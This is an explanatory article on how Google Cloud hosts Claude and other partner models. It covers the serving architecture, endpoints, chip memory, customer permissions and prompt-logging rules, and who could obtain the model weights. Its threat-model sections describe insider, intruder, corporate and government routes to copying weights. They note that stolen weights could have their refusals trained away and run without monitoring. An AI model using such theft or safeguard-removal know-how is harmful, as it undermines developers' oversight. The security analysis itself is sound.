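# How Google's Vertex AI hosts Claude and other partner models, and who can reach their weights

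## Vertex AI, partner models and the two things that need protecting

Vertex AI is a platform for building and running software that uses artificial intelligence. It belongs to Google Cloud, the part of Google that rents computers, storage and software to other organisations. Google launched Vertex AI in May 2021 and renamed it the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, or Agent Platform for short, in April 2026. Customers can use Google's Gemini models there, as well as models from other companies, which Google calls partner models. Claude, made by Anthropic, is one of these partner models.

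When a customer asks Claude a question through Vertex AI, Google's machines compute the answer, which requires a complete working copy of the model. Google therefore holds a copy of what is probably Anthropic's most valuable asset, while selling a rival product in the same catalogue. Hardware, software, staff rules and contracts determine who could take that copy and what would stop them.

### What weights are, and why nobody can take back a stolen copy

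A language model is a long calculation with a fixed form and many adjustable numbers, called weights. The software cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those lists through a stack of layers. The simplest kind of layer computes y = Wx + b, where x is the incoming list, W is a large grid of numbers and b is another list. The last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next. The weights include the entries in W and b. They start out random, so the model at first produces gibberish, and training nudges them over trillions of tokens until the predictions become good. Researchers have published the general form of the calculation many times, and most of what the developer has paid for is in the weights.

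To run a model for customers, an operator loads its weights into the memory of accelerators, which are chips designed for this kind of arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. A large model needs several chips. When a request arrives, the chips use the weights to compute one token, add it to the text, and repeat the calculation for the next. This makes the weights harder to protect, because they must stay in working memory, in a form the chips can compute with, for as long as the service is open and wherever the operator offers it. Serving a model from more regions requires more copies of the weights. Google Cloud's documentation on partner models describes regional endpoints (the network addresses to which customers send requests), wider ones for the United States and the European Union, and a global one, where Google may process a request in any region that supports the model.

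The customer receives only text, never the weights. Anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without Anthropic. Anthropic does not publish Claude's size, but a model with a trillion weights at one byte each would take up one terabyte, which fits on a wallet-sized portable drive.

Most leaks from a computer system have some remedy. An administrator can change a stolen password or cancel a stolen access key, because both are useful only against a system the owner still controls. A copy of a model's weights works as well as the original and doesn't depend on any system the developer controls. The original also stays in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week of the announcement, somebody had posted them for public download, and Meta's takedown notices did not get them back. A court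 can order a known holder to delete a file, but it can do little about copies that nobody knows of. Whoever has the weights can also train away the model's refusals to help with dangerous requests and run it without the developer's monitoring.

A thief's gains are limited. Running a large model takes expensive hardware and people who know how to use it, and a stolen copy becomes outdated as Anthropic releases replacements, which it has been doing within months. Having an outdated ​model is probably a bigger problem for a thief who wants to sell a competing service than for one who wants to misuse a particular ability, since the stolen copy keeps the abilities it had.

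### From Vertex AI to Agent Platform

The name changed on April 22, 2026, when Google made Vertex AI part of the new Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). The platform also took in Agent Builder, Google's toolkit for agents (programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps), and Agent Builder's features got new names. Campus Technology's *Google Intros New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) reports that Google presented the platform at its Cloud Next conference as an evolution of Vertex AI with newer tools for connecting, governing and securing agents. The old name still appears in Google's current instructions, where a request to Claude includes the version string "vertex-2023-10-16".

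Customers find models and switch them on in a catalogue called Model Garden. *Announcing Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on Vertex AI* (Bardoliwalla, 2025), written by a then product director at Google, put the number of models there at more than 200 in May 2025. Some are Google's own. Others are open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, so there is nothing to steal. The partner models that matter here are proprietary. Google Cloud currently lists Claude beside OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, xAI's Grok 4.7, Meta's Muse Wonder and several models from the French company Mistral, with the OpenAI and Meta models still in preview. Google offers all of these as managed services, which means customers send requests without setting up any machines.

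Google announced in August 2023 that Claude 2 would join Vertex AI's Model Garden, and it made Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku generally available in March 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successors followed. Bardoliwalla reported that more than 4,000 customers had started using Claude on Vertex AI by the time Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 arrived on May 22, 2025. The newest Claude model on the platform is Claude Fable 5.2, which Google made generally available on November 9, 2026, and sells alongside Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Google Cloud's product page for Claude now lists two services, one that Google manages and one that Anthropic manages.

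### Two assets with different owners

A hospital might use Claude through Google's Vertex AI to summarise patient notes. Anthropic made the model, but Google runs the machines that host it. Those machines hold two things worth protecting: the hospital's prompts and responses, and Anthropic's weights.

The hospital and Anthropic both have to trust Google. The hospital would not want Anthropic to read its patients' notes, and Google Cloud tells customers that it does not share prompts and responses with third parties when they use partner models. Anthropic does not want the hospital or anyone else to have the weights.

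A control can protect one of these assets and do nothing for the other. Suppose the hospital encrypts its stored files on Google Cloud with a key that it controls. If it withdraws the key, nobody who copies the disk can read the files, including Google's engineers. But if one of those engineers copies Claude's weights from the serving machines, the hospital's key makes no difference, because it doesn't encrypt the weights. The same weights are also used to serve a bank and a law firm, so they can't be locked with a key that belongs to one customer.

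A measure can also help protect a model's weights without protecting customer data. If an operator capped the traffic leaving the serving machines at one megabyte per second, copying out a terabyte of weights would take eleven or twelve days, which might be long enough for somebody to notice. A page of patient notes is only a few kilobytes, so it could be copied out in a fraction of a second.

The distinction between customer data and model weights matters because cloud companies don't write their security promises about both. Google Cloud's documentation on partner models covers prompts, responses, the location of stored data and compliance certificates, but does not mention weights. When reading such a document, it helps to ask whose property each control protects before asking how strong the control is.

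### What Google is to Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and the filings for the share sale describe its dealings with Google in unusual detail. Google is Anthropic's investor, supplier, reseller and competitor, all on a large scale.

*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put Google's stake at 13.4%, or about 1.77 billion shares, worth about $147 billion at the offering price of $83. Google had invested about $23 billion beforehand and added about $10 billion in a private sale at the same price. Its shares are all Class N stock, which carries no vote except where the law requires one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes holders of this stock as mainly strategic business partners. Google's shares therefore give it almost no say in who runs Anthropic or how Anthropic guards its models.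 Google does have separate financial leverage, because it can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

Anthropic also buys computing from Google. It has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, or more than $16 billion a year, whether or not it uses what it pays for. Anthropic's hardware includes Google's TPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). Google owns the machines it rents out in its data centres, so Claude's weights are presumably on Google's hardware for Anthropic's own computing as well as for the resale of Claude.

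As a reseller, Google takes a fee when customers buy Claude through their cloud accounts. Lichtenberg found in the prospectus that Anthropic earned 11% of its revenue through the Google, Amazon and Microsoft marketplaces in 2023, and that this share had grown to about 44% for January to September 2026. Reuters calculated that Anthropic sold about $2.16 billion through Amazon and Google in 2025 and paid them about $351 million in fees, or 16 cents on the dollar, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn. Neither set of figures separates Google from the other clouds.

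Claude competes with Google's own models in the same catalogue, and rival releases sometimes come within a day of each other. According to Google Cloud's release notes, Claude Fable 5.2 became generally available on November 9, 2026, and Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's frontier model for coding, finance and science among other things, on November 10. Google pitches Fable 5.2 to its customers for the same three uses. Two more Gemini 4 models followed by November 18.

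In a filing quoted by Lichtenberg, Anthropic tells investors that the conflicts of interest in these arrangements are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Google's financial ties to Anthropic probably make it less likely to steal the weights deliberately, since it would be risking a $147 billion holding and a customer that owes it $121.3 billion for a model that its own models already compete with. But that incentive applies only to decisions by Google's leadership, not to a single engineer with a buyer waiting, and it would weaken if the shares fell or relations between the two companies broke down. A more realistic worry than theft may be one that Anthropic also warns about, that the cloud companies could gain insight into its operations that helps their competing work. Anthropic would also find it hard to leave Google if it disliked how Google guards its models. Any terms it negotiated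 on that point are in a hosting contract that neither company has published.

### Who might take the weights

It helps to keep five possible takers apart, because a barrier that stops one of them may not even slow another.

1. An outside intruder starts with no access at all. It has to get in, through a stolen password or a software flaw or a supplier, then find the machines or the storage that hold the weights, and then move a very large file out unnoticed. The intruder could be a criminal gang. It could also be a foreign intelligence service, with far more money and patience.

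2. Another cloud customer already has an account and runs its own programs on Google's hardware. The danger is that it breaks through the separation between its rented machine and the systems around it. A customer can also put a huge number of questions to Claude and train an imitation on the answers, which people in the field call distillation, but that is a different problem. The imitator ends up with a model that behaves somewhat like Claude and never has Claude's weights.

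3. A Google employee starts on the inside, with a badge, a login and some knowledge of where things are. The possibility is not far-fetched. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files to a personal account. Those files described the chips and software of Google's AI data centres and were Google's own secrets, not a partner's weights.

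4. Google as a company means a decision by its management, carried out through normal channels. This taker owns the machines, writes much of the software on them and employs the people who read the logs. A control that Google alone operates can't really stop Google; the most it can do is leave a trace for somebody else to find. Against this taker Anthropic has its contract, the law, Google's financial interest, and any hardware protection that still holds when the owner of the machine is the adversary.

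5. A government with legal power over Google does not need to break in, because it can give an order. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid warrant can make an American provider hand over data that it stores abroad, although Congress had emails and customers' files in mind when it passed the law, and how far it reaches to a partner's weights is unclear. Other governments have power over the data centres on their own soil. That Washington is willing to use its power over AI companies is no longer in much doubt: Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, told investors in June that the government could shut the business down. Taking a model off the market is a different act from obtaining a copy of it, and a much more visible one. An order to Google for the weights could come with a ban on telling Anthropic.

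## How Claude is served on Google Cloud and who runs the servers

Getting the weights requires access to a machine that holds them. This section follows one request from a customer's program to the chips and back to show which machines those are and who operates them. Google and Anthropic document the first half of that route in detail, including the exact address. Google has published only general remarks about the second half, where the weights are, and the rest is inferred from how large models work.

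### How a request gets in

To start using Claude, the hospital that wants summaries of its patient notes would create a Google Cloud project, which groups a customer's resources, permissions and bills, and then enable a Claude model on the model's page in Model Garden. The hospital would have no servers to set up, because Google Cloud offers the Claude models as "fully managed and serverless".

The hospital's program then needs a credential. Google-managed Claude has no API key of its own and uses Google Cloud's ordinary login system. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, a developer logs in with Google's command-line tool, and Anthropic's client software picks up the credentials. Each request carries an access token, a string that expires after an hour by default. The account behind the token must also have a role that includes the permission "aiplatform.endpoints.predict".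 Google checks this itself, so Anthropic takes no part in deciding whether to allow a particular request.

Google Cloud's *Request predictions with Claude models* gives the format of the address for requests, which contains a location, the customer's project, the publisher ("anthropic"), the model (for example "claude-opus-5-5") and a method. The method "rawPredict" returns the whole answer at once, while "streamRawPredict" sends it as Claude writes. The body of the request contains the conversation, a limit on the length of the answer and a version string. It is almost the same as the body of a request sent directly to Anthropic, except that the model's name is in the address instead. Google's front-end machines can therefore check the permission and choose a destination from the token and the address alone. The "raw" in the method's name suggests that they then pass the body to the model's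 servers largely unchanged.

### Where Google may send it

The location in the address decides how much freedom Google has in choosing a data centre. Google-managed Claude has three kinds of endpoint.

| Endpoint | Where Google may run the request | Claude models | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Any region with spare capacity | Includes everything newer than Sonnet 4.6 | Standard |
| Multi-region | Any region in the United States, or any in the European Union | Includes everything newer than Sonnet 4.6 | 10% more |
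| Regional | Only the region that the customer names | Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | 10% more |

Anthropic recommends the global endpoint to customers who don't mind where their requests are processed. For example, if the us-central1 region in Iowa runs short of chips, Google redirects the traffic to europe-west1 in Belgium or to another region with room, according to two Google employees in *Claude at scale on Google Cloud* (Larbi and Nardini, 2026). The customer's program doesn't have to do anything and may not detect the change.

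A hospital with legal duties about patient data might well object to its notes crossing the Atlantic. Its administrators can prevent this across the whole organisation with a policy setting that blocks requests to the global endpoint, according to Google Cloud's *use partner models*. The hospital would then use a multi-region endpoint or, for an older model, a regional one. A customer who wants to reserve capacity at a fixed fee, which Google calls provisioned throughput, also needs a regional endpoint.

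Every Claude model released since Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, from Opus 4.7 in April to Fable 5.2 in November, is available only on endpoints where Google picks the region. The Chinese financial outlet 金融界's *谷歌云开放Anthropic托管Claude部署选项，企业可在模型发布首日使用最新版* (2026) lists the Asia-Pacific among the areas where Google-managed Claude can keep a customer's data. But the multi-region endpoints cover only the United States and the European Union, so a Tokyo hospital that has to keep its data nearby appears to be limited to models from February or earlier.

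A customer's choice of endpoint determines where its prompts may go, but only indirectly influences where Google puts the weights. Google needs a copy of the model in Belgium if it promises to answer requests there, whereas one well-equipped site anywhere in the European Union would be enough if it promises only to stay within the Union. Keeping the newest models off the regional endpoints may therefore reduce the number of sites that hold them, which would be good for security, though scarce chips are a more likely reason for the restriction.

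### What happens on the chips

Larbi and Nardini describe a serving layer behind the endpoints that passes each request to a cluster of AI chips in one of the regions. Google decides how many machines to run, starts more when demand rises, spreads the load between them and moves traffic away from those that fail. Larbi and Nardini don't say whether the clusters that run Claude use Google's TPUs or Nvidia's GPUs, or who wrote the serving software that runs on them. Google may have written it, or Anthropic may deliver its own together with the weights.

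Either way, the chips first pass the whole prompt through the model's layers in one go. Each layer produces intermediate numbers for every token, which are stored because they are used again to generate later tokens. Engineers call this store the KV cache, for "keys and values". The chips then generate the answer, using both the weights and the cache for every token.

If the hospital asked for a stream, the server sends each piece of text as soon as it is ready, using a common web standard called server-sent events. The connection stays open until the answer is complete. Customers who repeatedly send the same long opening, such as a set of instructions or a legal document, can have Google store the work already done on it. Larbi and Nardini report that this cuts the delay by up to 80% and the cost by up to 90%.

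The same chips hold both the patient notes and the weights in memory while the server produces an answer. The server can then discard the notes, unless the hospital has asked for caching or logging, but the weights stay in memory.

### How many chips one copy takes up

Anthropic publishes no parameter count for Claude, so the example here is again a model with a trillion weights, which takes up 1,000 GB at one byte per weight.

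Ironwood, the seventh generation of Google's TPU, has 192 GB of fast memory per chip, so one copy of the 1,000 GB model needs at least six chips.

Six chips is the minimum, and more may be needed because the KV cache has to fit as well. Six chips have 1,152 GB of memory, which leaves 152 GB after the weights are loaded. The cache needed per token depends on the model's design, which Anthropic doesn't publish either. If the model has 100 layers and each layer keeps 2,048 one-byte numbers per token, a plausible figure for a large model, each token needs about 205 kilobytes. Google-managed Claude accepts up to a million tokens at once on its recent models, and a request of that size would need about 205 GB of cache, more than six chips would have left. Eight chips would leave 536 GB, enough for two such requests.

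Other assumptions change the number of chips but not the overall conclusion. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone would need eleven Ironwood chips, and at half a byte they would need three. On chips with 288 GB of memory, such as Nvidia's B300, the original 1,000 GB would fit on four.

No single chip holds the whole model, so a thief who read one chip's memory would get about a sixth of it. This protection is limited, because the program that loads the model has to put every part in the right place, and it runs on the ordinary computers the chips are attached to. An intruder who controls that program, or who can read the file it loads from, could get the whole model without reading the chips' memory.

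### Where the copies are

Google has not published where it stores Claude's weights or how it loads them onto the chips, but some steps are unavoidable. Anthropic has to hand over a file of the weights, or give Google's systems access to one already in a Google data centre. Google has to keep the file in durable storage, because accelerator memory loses its contents when the power goes off. When a new server starts, a program reads the file, splits it up and writes each part into the memory of the right chip. If the file is encrypted on disk, as is normal in cloud storage, some program must also have the key and decrypt the file during loading. Someone with the right access could copy the weights at any of these steps.

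Every location that serves Claude needs a complete copy of the weights in a form its chips can use, because reading them over a network from one well-guarded building would be too slow. An Ironwood chip reads its own memory at about 7.4 terabytes per second, so six of them can read 1,000 GB of weights in about a fiftieth of a second, and they would repeat this for every token. A network link that carries 100 gigabits per second would take 80 seconds to move the same amount, and at that speed a two-hundred-word answer would take about six hours. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, but which ones they use changes from token to token, so the chips need all of them close by.

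However, eighty seconds is acceptable for loading a server once, so Google may keep the stored file in only a few places and send it to a region when needed. A stored copy in each region, or at least on each continent, seems more likely, because Google starts and stops servers as demand changes and probably wouldn't want a restart in Belgium to depend on a connection to Iowa.

There are probably many more working copies of a model than regions. One group of six or eight chips can serve only a limited number of people, so a busy region runs many groups, each with its own copy. If Google ran twenty groups in each of ten regions, there would be two hundred working copies of one model, though these numbers are invented and the real ones could be far higher. Anthropic also lists 21 Claude models for the Google-managed service, although the less popular ones presumably run on few machines.

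Anthropic itself no longer serves some of those models. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 went out of service on the platforms that Anthropic operates in June 2026, and Opus 4.1 followed in August. Anthropic still lists all three for the Google-managed service as "deprecated", meaning that they work but customers should move off them. Google sets its own retirement dates, so it decides how long these older copies stay in use and may be running weights that Anthropic has already taken off its own servers. A retirement date is only when customers' requests will start to fail, so Anthropic can't tell from it when Google will delete the files from its disks.

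### Three ways to host another company's model

For Google-managed Claude, Google operates the servers, sets usage limits, bills customers and processes their data. Google Cloud offers two other arrangements, one for Claude and one for some other companies' models. The last row of the table is an inference.

| | Google-managed Claude | Anthropic-managed Claude | Self-deployed partner model |
|---|---|---|---|
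| Who runs the service | Google | Anthropic | The customer, within limits set by Google |
| Whose hardware | Google's | Google's | Google's, rented by the customer |
| Who processes prompts and responses | Google | Anthropic | The customer, in its own cloud environment |
| Where the customer can keep the processing | United States, European Union, or one region for older models | United States | The region where the customer deploys the model |
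| Main controls for the customer | Google's permissions, VPC Service Controls, customer-managed encryption keys | Google's permissions and audit logs, Anthropic's workspace settings | The customer's own permissions and network rules |
| Who could reach the weights | Google staff and programs that maintain the servers or the storage | Anthropic, and Google through its control of the hardware | Google, and the customer if the barriers around the model fail |

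Michael Gerstenhaber, a vice president at Google Cloud, announced the general availability of Anthropic-managed Claude on October 23, 2026. *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) calls the older, Google-managed service the "in-boundary" option, referring to the boundary around the customer's data. Prompts and responses go to Anthropic in the Anthropic-managed service, but in the Google-managed one they stay with Google, which a customer such as a hospital has presumably already vetted.

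Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing the new service as "the Claude API, run by Anthropic and reached through your Google Cloud project". A customer subscribes through Google's marketplace, logs in with Google credentials and pays Google, but Anthropic's software handles the requests. Customers get new models and features on the day Anthropic releases them. The Google-managed service lacks quite a few of those features, including Anthropic's file storage and its tool for letting Claude run code. But customers of the Anthropic-run service have less choice over where their data is processed and stored. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, a customer can restrict the computation to the United States or allow it anywhere, and Anthropic stores data only in the United States. A European hospital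 that needs to keep its data in Europe would have to use the Google-managed service.

Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* says that the models in the Anthropic-managed service also run on Google Cloud, so their weights are still physically in Google's hands. The two services differ in who has a routine reason to access those weights. A company that operates a service has to install new versions, find out why a server crashed and sometimes inspect what was in its memory at the time, and for Claude most of that memory is weights. In the Google-managed service, Google's engineers, or programs they control, do this work. In the Anthropic-managed service, Anthropic can do it. Google still owns the machines and may be able to reach the weights, depending on whether its hardware prevents this, but it has no routine reason to do so.

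The new service gives Anthropic a safer arrangement but leaves the older one in place. When a customer switches, its prompts move to the new service, but the weights stay on Google's serving machines for everyone else. If Google's own staff were the main worry, Anthropic would gain little until it closed the Google-managed service or kept its best models out of it. It has done neither, and Fable 5.2 is available in both services.

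### When the customer runs the model

In the third arrangement, the customer is the one who must be kept away from the weights. C# Corner's *Google Cloud Expands Vertex AI with Self-Deployable Proprietary Models in Your VPC* describes how Google began to let customers run some partners' proprietary models inside their own virtual private cloud, a section of Google's network reserved for one customer. A bank that doesn't want to send its prompts to a shared service can run the model there instead.

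Google says that customers cannot export the weights of a self-deployed model. Google could not enforce this on an ordinary rented machine, where the customer is the administrator and can copy any file. It therefore has to withhold administrator rights. The customer may start and stop the model, send it prompts and pay for the chips, but must not be able to log in to the machine, attach its disk to another machine or read the storage from which the weights are loaded. Vertex AI's ordinary model endpoints have long run on machines that Google administers and connects to the customer's network, and self-deployed models probably do too.

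If so, the restriction applies to customers but not to Google, which still administers the machines. It does show that Google is willing to treat a partner's weights as something to protect in their own right. Claude is not offered for self-deployment, as Anthropic describes only the two managed services on Google Cloud. That is probably sensible, because the security of self-deployed weights would depend on the barriers around every customer's deployment, and there are thousands of customers.

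### What Google says about hosting OpenAI's models

Google has disclosed slightly more about how it hosts the models of another rival, OpenAI. On October 21, 2026, it announced that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna would join Model Garden. According to Digital Matters, Google said in the announcement that it hosts these models on dedicated infrastructure behind isolated gateways. Customers also get VPC Service Controls and a single audit log. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI*, reports that Google also plans to add Confidential Compute, which would keep data encrypted in memory during processing.

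A gateway is a server that traffic must pass through to enter or leave a system. How well an isolated gateway would protect OpenAI's weights depends on where it is placed. If everything leaving the serving machines has to go through it, and it lets out only answers to customers, copying out a terabyte would be very hard. If it sits only between the customers and the model, an engineer who comes in through Google's internal network would bypass it. "Dedicated" is ambiguous too, since it could mean machines that run only OpenAI's models or machines set aside for one customer. Google made these statements alongside promises that customers' prompts and outputs would stay within their own data boundary and would not be used to train anyone's foundation models, so it was probably referring to the protection of customers' data. According to Digital Matters, neither company says who operates the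 servers from day to day.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026) describes the service as open by invitation only, for development and internal testing, and closed to products in live use. OpenAI and Google said in October that the models would become available in the coming weeks, according to KSL's *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud*. By early December, Google's catalogue listed a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, still marked as a preview.

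Larbi and Nardini describe Claude's endpoints, permissions, network boundary and logs, but they don't mention dedicated infrastructure or isolated gateways. The closest feature they describe is provisioned throughput, which reserves computing capacity for a paying customer and keeps other people's traffic off it to make speed predictable. The omission doesn't show that Google guards Claude less carefully than GPT-6. Google may well host both in the same way and have described only one of them, or OpenAI may have wanted the wording in the announcement. Readers can't tell from what Google has written about Claude whether it sits behind an isolated gateway.

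### The withdrawal of June 2026

Events in June 2026 showed that the US government can have Anthropic's models switched off. Gerstenhaber (2026) announced on June 9 that Claude Fable 5 was generally available on Google Cloud, the same day Anthropic released it. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The two models were presumably Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released together.

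The withdrawal also affected Google's servers. In a developer forum post about the arrival of Claude Sonnet 5, Google Cloud told customers that "Fable 5 will also be returning soon". Anthropic's published retirement dates suggest that Sonnet 5 came out on June 30, which would put the post at the very end of the withdrawal. By September, Google Cloud's list of Claude models included Fable 5 again, along with its successor, Fable 5.1.

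It isn't clear what Google did with the weights during those 19 days. The quickest way to take a model out of service is to refuse requests at the front end and leave everything else unchanged. Google could also have stopped the serving programs, which would have freed expensive chips for other work, and kept the stored files. Or it could have deleted the files too and obtained them from Anthropic again at the end of June. Customers would have noticed no difference. The model's quick return doesn't show that Google kept the files, since moving a terabyte between data centres takes minutes. Keeping them would have been easiest, though, especially if both companies expected the order to be temporary.

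Only the deletion would have reduced the risk of theft. A model that customers can't use may still be on a disk, and an insider who could copy it on June 11 could probably have copied it on June 13. Withdrawing a model also doesn't bring back copies that are already in data centres abroad, even though the order rests on export controls.

The episode also gives some idea of who controls Claude on Google Cloud. The government put its demand to Anthropic, and a model on Google's machines became unavailable. Google may have acted because Anthropic asked it to, because their contract required it, or because its own lawyers saw a risk in continuing. Whatever the reason, Anthropic needed Google to carry out the withdrawal, unless Anthropic can disable those copies remotely. Both companies had an interest in complying, since neither could risk defying the Commerce Department. A case in which Anthropic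 wanted a model switched off and Google did not would better show who is in charge. The closest example is the setting of retirement dates, where Google keeps its own calendar. With Anthropic-managed Claude, Anthropic could have stopped the service itself, but in June that option was still four months from general release.

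## Who may call the models and who sees the prompts

The customer's own administrators, Google and, for a few models, Anthropic decide who can prompt Claude on Google Cloud. Since June 2026, customers using Anthropic's strongest models have usually also had to let Google keep every prompt and answer for weeks. Many customers disliked this requirement, and Google's and Anthropic's descriptions of it differ slightly.

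### The customer's own permissions

At the hospital, different people would probably enable Claude and use it. Whoever enables it needs the Consumer Procurement Entitlement Manager role, which Google Cloud requires for enabling any partner model. The hospital's policies must also allow the Cloud Commerce Consumer Procurement API, which handles purchases of these models. The people and programs that send prompts need the prediction permission, which comes with the standard Agent Platform User role. A doctor with only that role can use Claude once a colleague has enabled it, but can't enable another company's model.

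By default, these permissions give access to every model in the catalogue. An administrator can restrict that access with the policy setting "vertexai.allowedModels", as Google Cloud's *Control access to Model Garden models* explains. Each entry specifies a publisher, a model and an action, such as "publishers/anthropic/models/claude-opus-5-5:predict". If the hospital puts only this entry on its list of allowed models, its staff can call only Claude Opus 5.5. A list of denied models blocks the models on it and leaves the rest open, presumably including any that Google adds later.

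The setting applies to everyone in an organisation, folder or project, so a hospital that wants to give Fable to its researchers and only Haiku to its ward staff needs separate projects. The administrator has to list models one by one, up to 500 entries, and can't block all third-party models with a single entry. A denial set for a folder normally overrides a permission set for a project inside it, but an administrator can configure the project to ignore the policies above it. For partner models, Google also keeps web search and structured outputs (answers in a fixed data format) off in any project that belongs to an organisation until an administrator allows them.

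### Models that Anthropic reserves for approved customers

A hospital with all of these permissions still could not call Claude Mythos. Google first offered Mythos Preview to selected customers on April 7, 2026, as Gerstenhaber announced. They got access through Project Glasswing, a programme in which chosen organisations test Anthropic's strongest models against their own systems. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still limits Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 to approved partners. For Mythos 5, these were the Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biology researchers, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

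Claude Fable is the version for everyone else. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model and that Fable adds safeguards, mainly for cybersecurity and biology. Forrester reports that the safeguards can block a question on these subjects or on chemistry and send it to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic told customers to expect this in fewer than 5% of sessions.

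Such safeguards hinder people who defend computer systems, since testing a hospital's network for weaknesses looks much like attacking it. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program that teams must apply to join. Secure.com's *What is a Cyber Verification Program (CVP)?* presents it as a way for defensive teams to keep their work from being blocked, and Futurum Group's *Ridge Security’s Entry into Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program* describes one security company's admission in May 2026. On Google Cloud, the programme covers Claude Opus from version 4.7 and Claude Sonnet from version 5. Approved customers use these models with the "advanced_ai_enabled" setting, which also makes that use subject to Google's stricter logging rules.

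### The Advanced AI Safety Addendum

Those rules are in an extra contract for models that Google labels "Advanced AI". According to Google Cloud, the label covers every version of Fable and Mythos, OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna, and the Opus and Sonnet models when a customer uses them within the Cyber Verification Program. It does not cover the Grok, Muse or Mistral models.

Before the hospital can enable Fable, someone must accept the contract in Model Garden on its behalf. That person needs a permission that belongs to the platform's administrator role and must confirm that they have the authority to bind the hospital. Google asks only once per project. The agreement lasts as long as the project and covers anything Google labels Advanced AI, so a hospital that accepted it for Fable 5 in June would not have to accept it again for Fable 5.2. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*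 requires Google to give 30 days' notice before applying the label to a feature that is already generally available.

Google Cloud turns off prompt logging by default for ordinary partner models. For Advanced AI, Google logs all prompts and responses and stores them for up to 30 days in the region or multi-region the customer chose for the project. Automated tools from both Google and the model's developer search the logs for signs of abuse. If they flag something, authorised Google employees may read the prompts and ask the customer for an explanation. A customer who doesn't respond, or whose abuse is serious or repeated, can lose access to all of Google Cloud. Google is not allowed to train models on the logs.

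The 30 days come from Google's documentation, but the addendum allows 60 and lets Google store the prompts outside the customer's account. Google last changed this text on May 27, 2026, about two weeks before Fable 5 came out, and may have wanted a margin. Google probably keeps prompts for 30 days in practice, but the addendum overrides the rest of the agreement wherever they conflict, so the hospital's lawyers would be wise to plan for 60. The addendum also overrides any earlier choice the customer made about logging, so a hospital that had negotiated an exemption would lose it for these models.

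The hospital also can't encrypt the logs with its own key, so it can't stop Google from reading these prompts by withdrawing the key. Google does apply its data location rules, its network boundary (VPC Service Controls) and its staff access records to the logs.

Google's terms for its own comparable model are less strict. For Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), Google keeps the logs inside the customer's environment, and its staff don't review them if the customer has a negotiated master agreement. Google may simply be passing on the stricter terms that Anthropic and OpenAI asked for, but the difference helps its own product. A bank choosing between Argon and Fable might well count it in Argon's favour.

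### Two statements about sharing prompts with Anthropic

Google Cloud tells users of partner models that their prompts and responses "are not shared with third-parties". But it also says, on its abuse monitoring page, that customers of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "must enable sharing this data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring". Both statements were on Google's site in late November 2026. Anthropic is a third party in any ordinary sense, so the first statement can't be true of every model unless the second is out of date.

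Anthropic describes the arrangement differently. When it introduced the retention rule in June, it told Google Cloud customers that "retained data stays in GCP" (Google Cloud Platform). Anthropic's *API and data retention* now says that Google must keep the data for 30 days for all six Fable and Mythos models, including the 5.2 versions, and that the data stays in Google's environment.

The same contradiction came up at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, which also resells Claude. Securosis, a security research firm, noted that AWS told customers their data would go to Anthropic and leave AWS's security boundary, while Anthropic said it would stay with AWS. Securosis pointed out that these statements could both be true if Anthropic's classifiers processed prompts that stayed on AWS's disks. Google's mention of tools from "Model Providers" would fit such an arrangement. AWS seems to have changed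 its position since then. The European edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS stores and processes the retained prompts itself and does not share them with the models' developers.

Google's sentence about sharing names only the two models from June. Elsewhere on the same page, Google applies the logging rules to all versions of Fable and Mythos, so it did update the page for later releases or at least wrote it with them in mind. Perhaps Anthropic dropped the sharing requirement with version 5.1, or perhaps nobody went back to that sentence. The change at AWS and Anthropic's current wording make it more likely that Anthropic no longer requires sharing for the newer models, and the requirement for Fable 5 may be a leftover too. For a customer of Google-managed Claude without a special exemption, the position in early December 2026 looks like this:

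| Claude models | Does Google keep the prompts? | Does Anthropic receive them? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, Sonnet and Haiku in ordinary use | Not by default | No |
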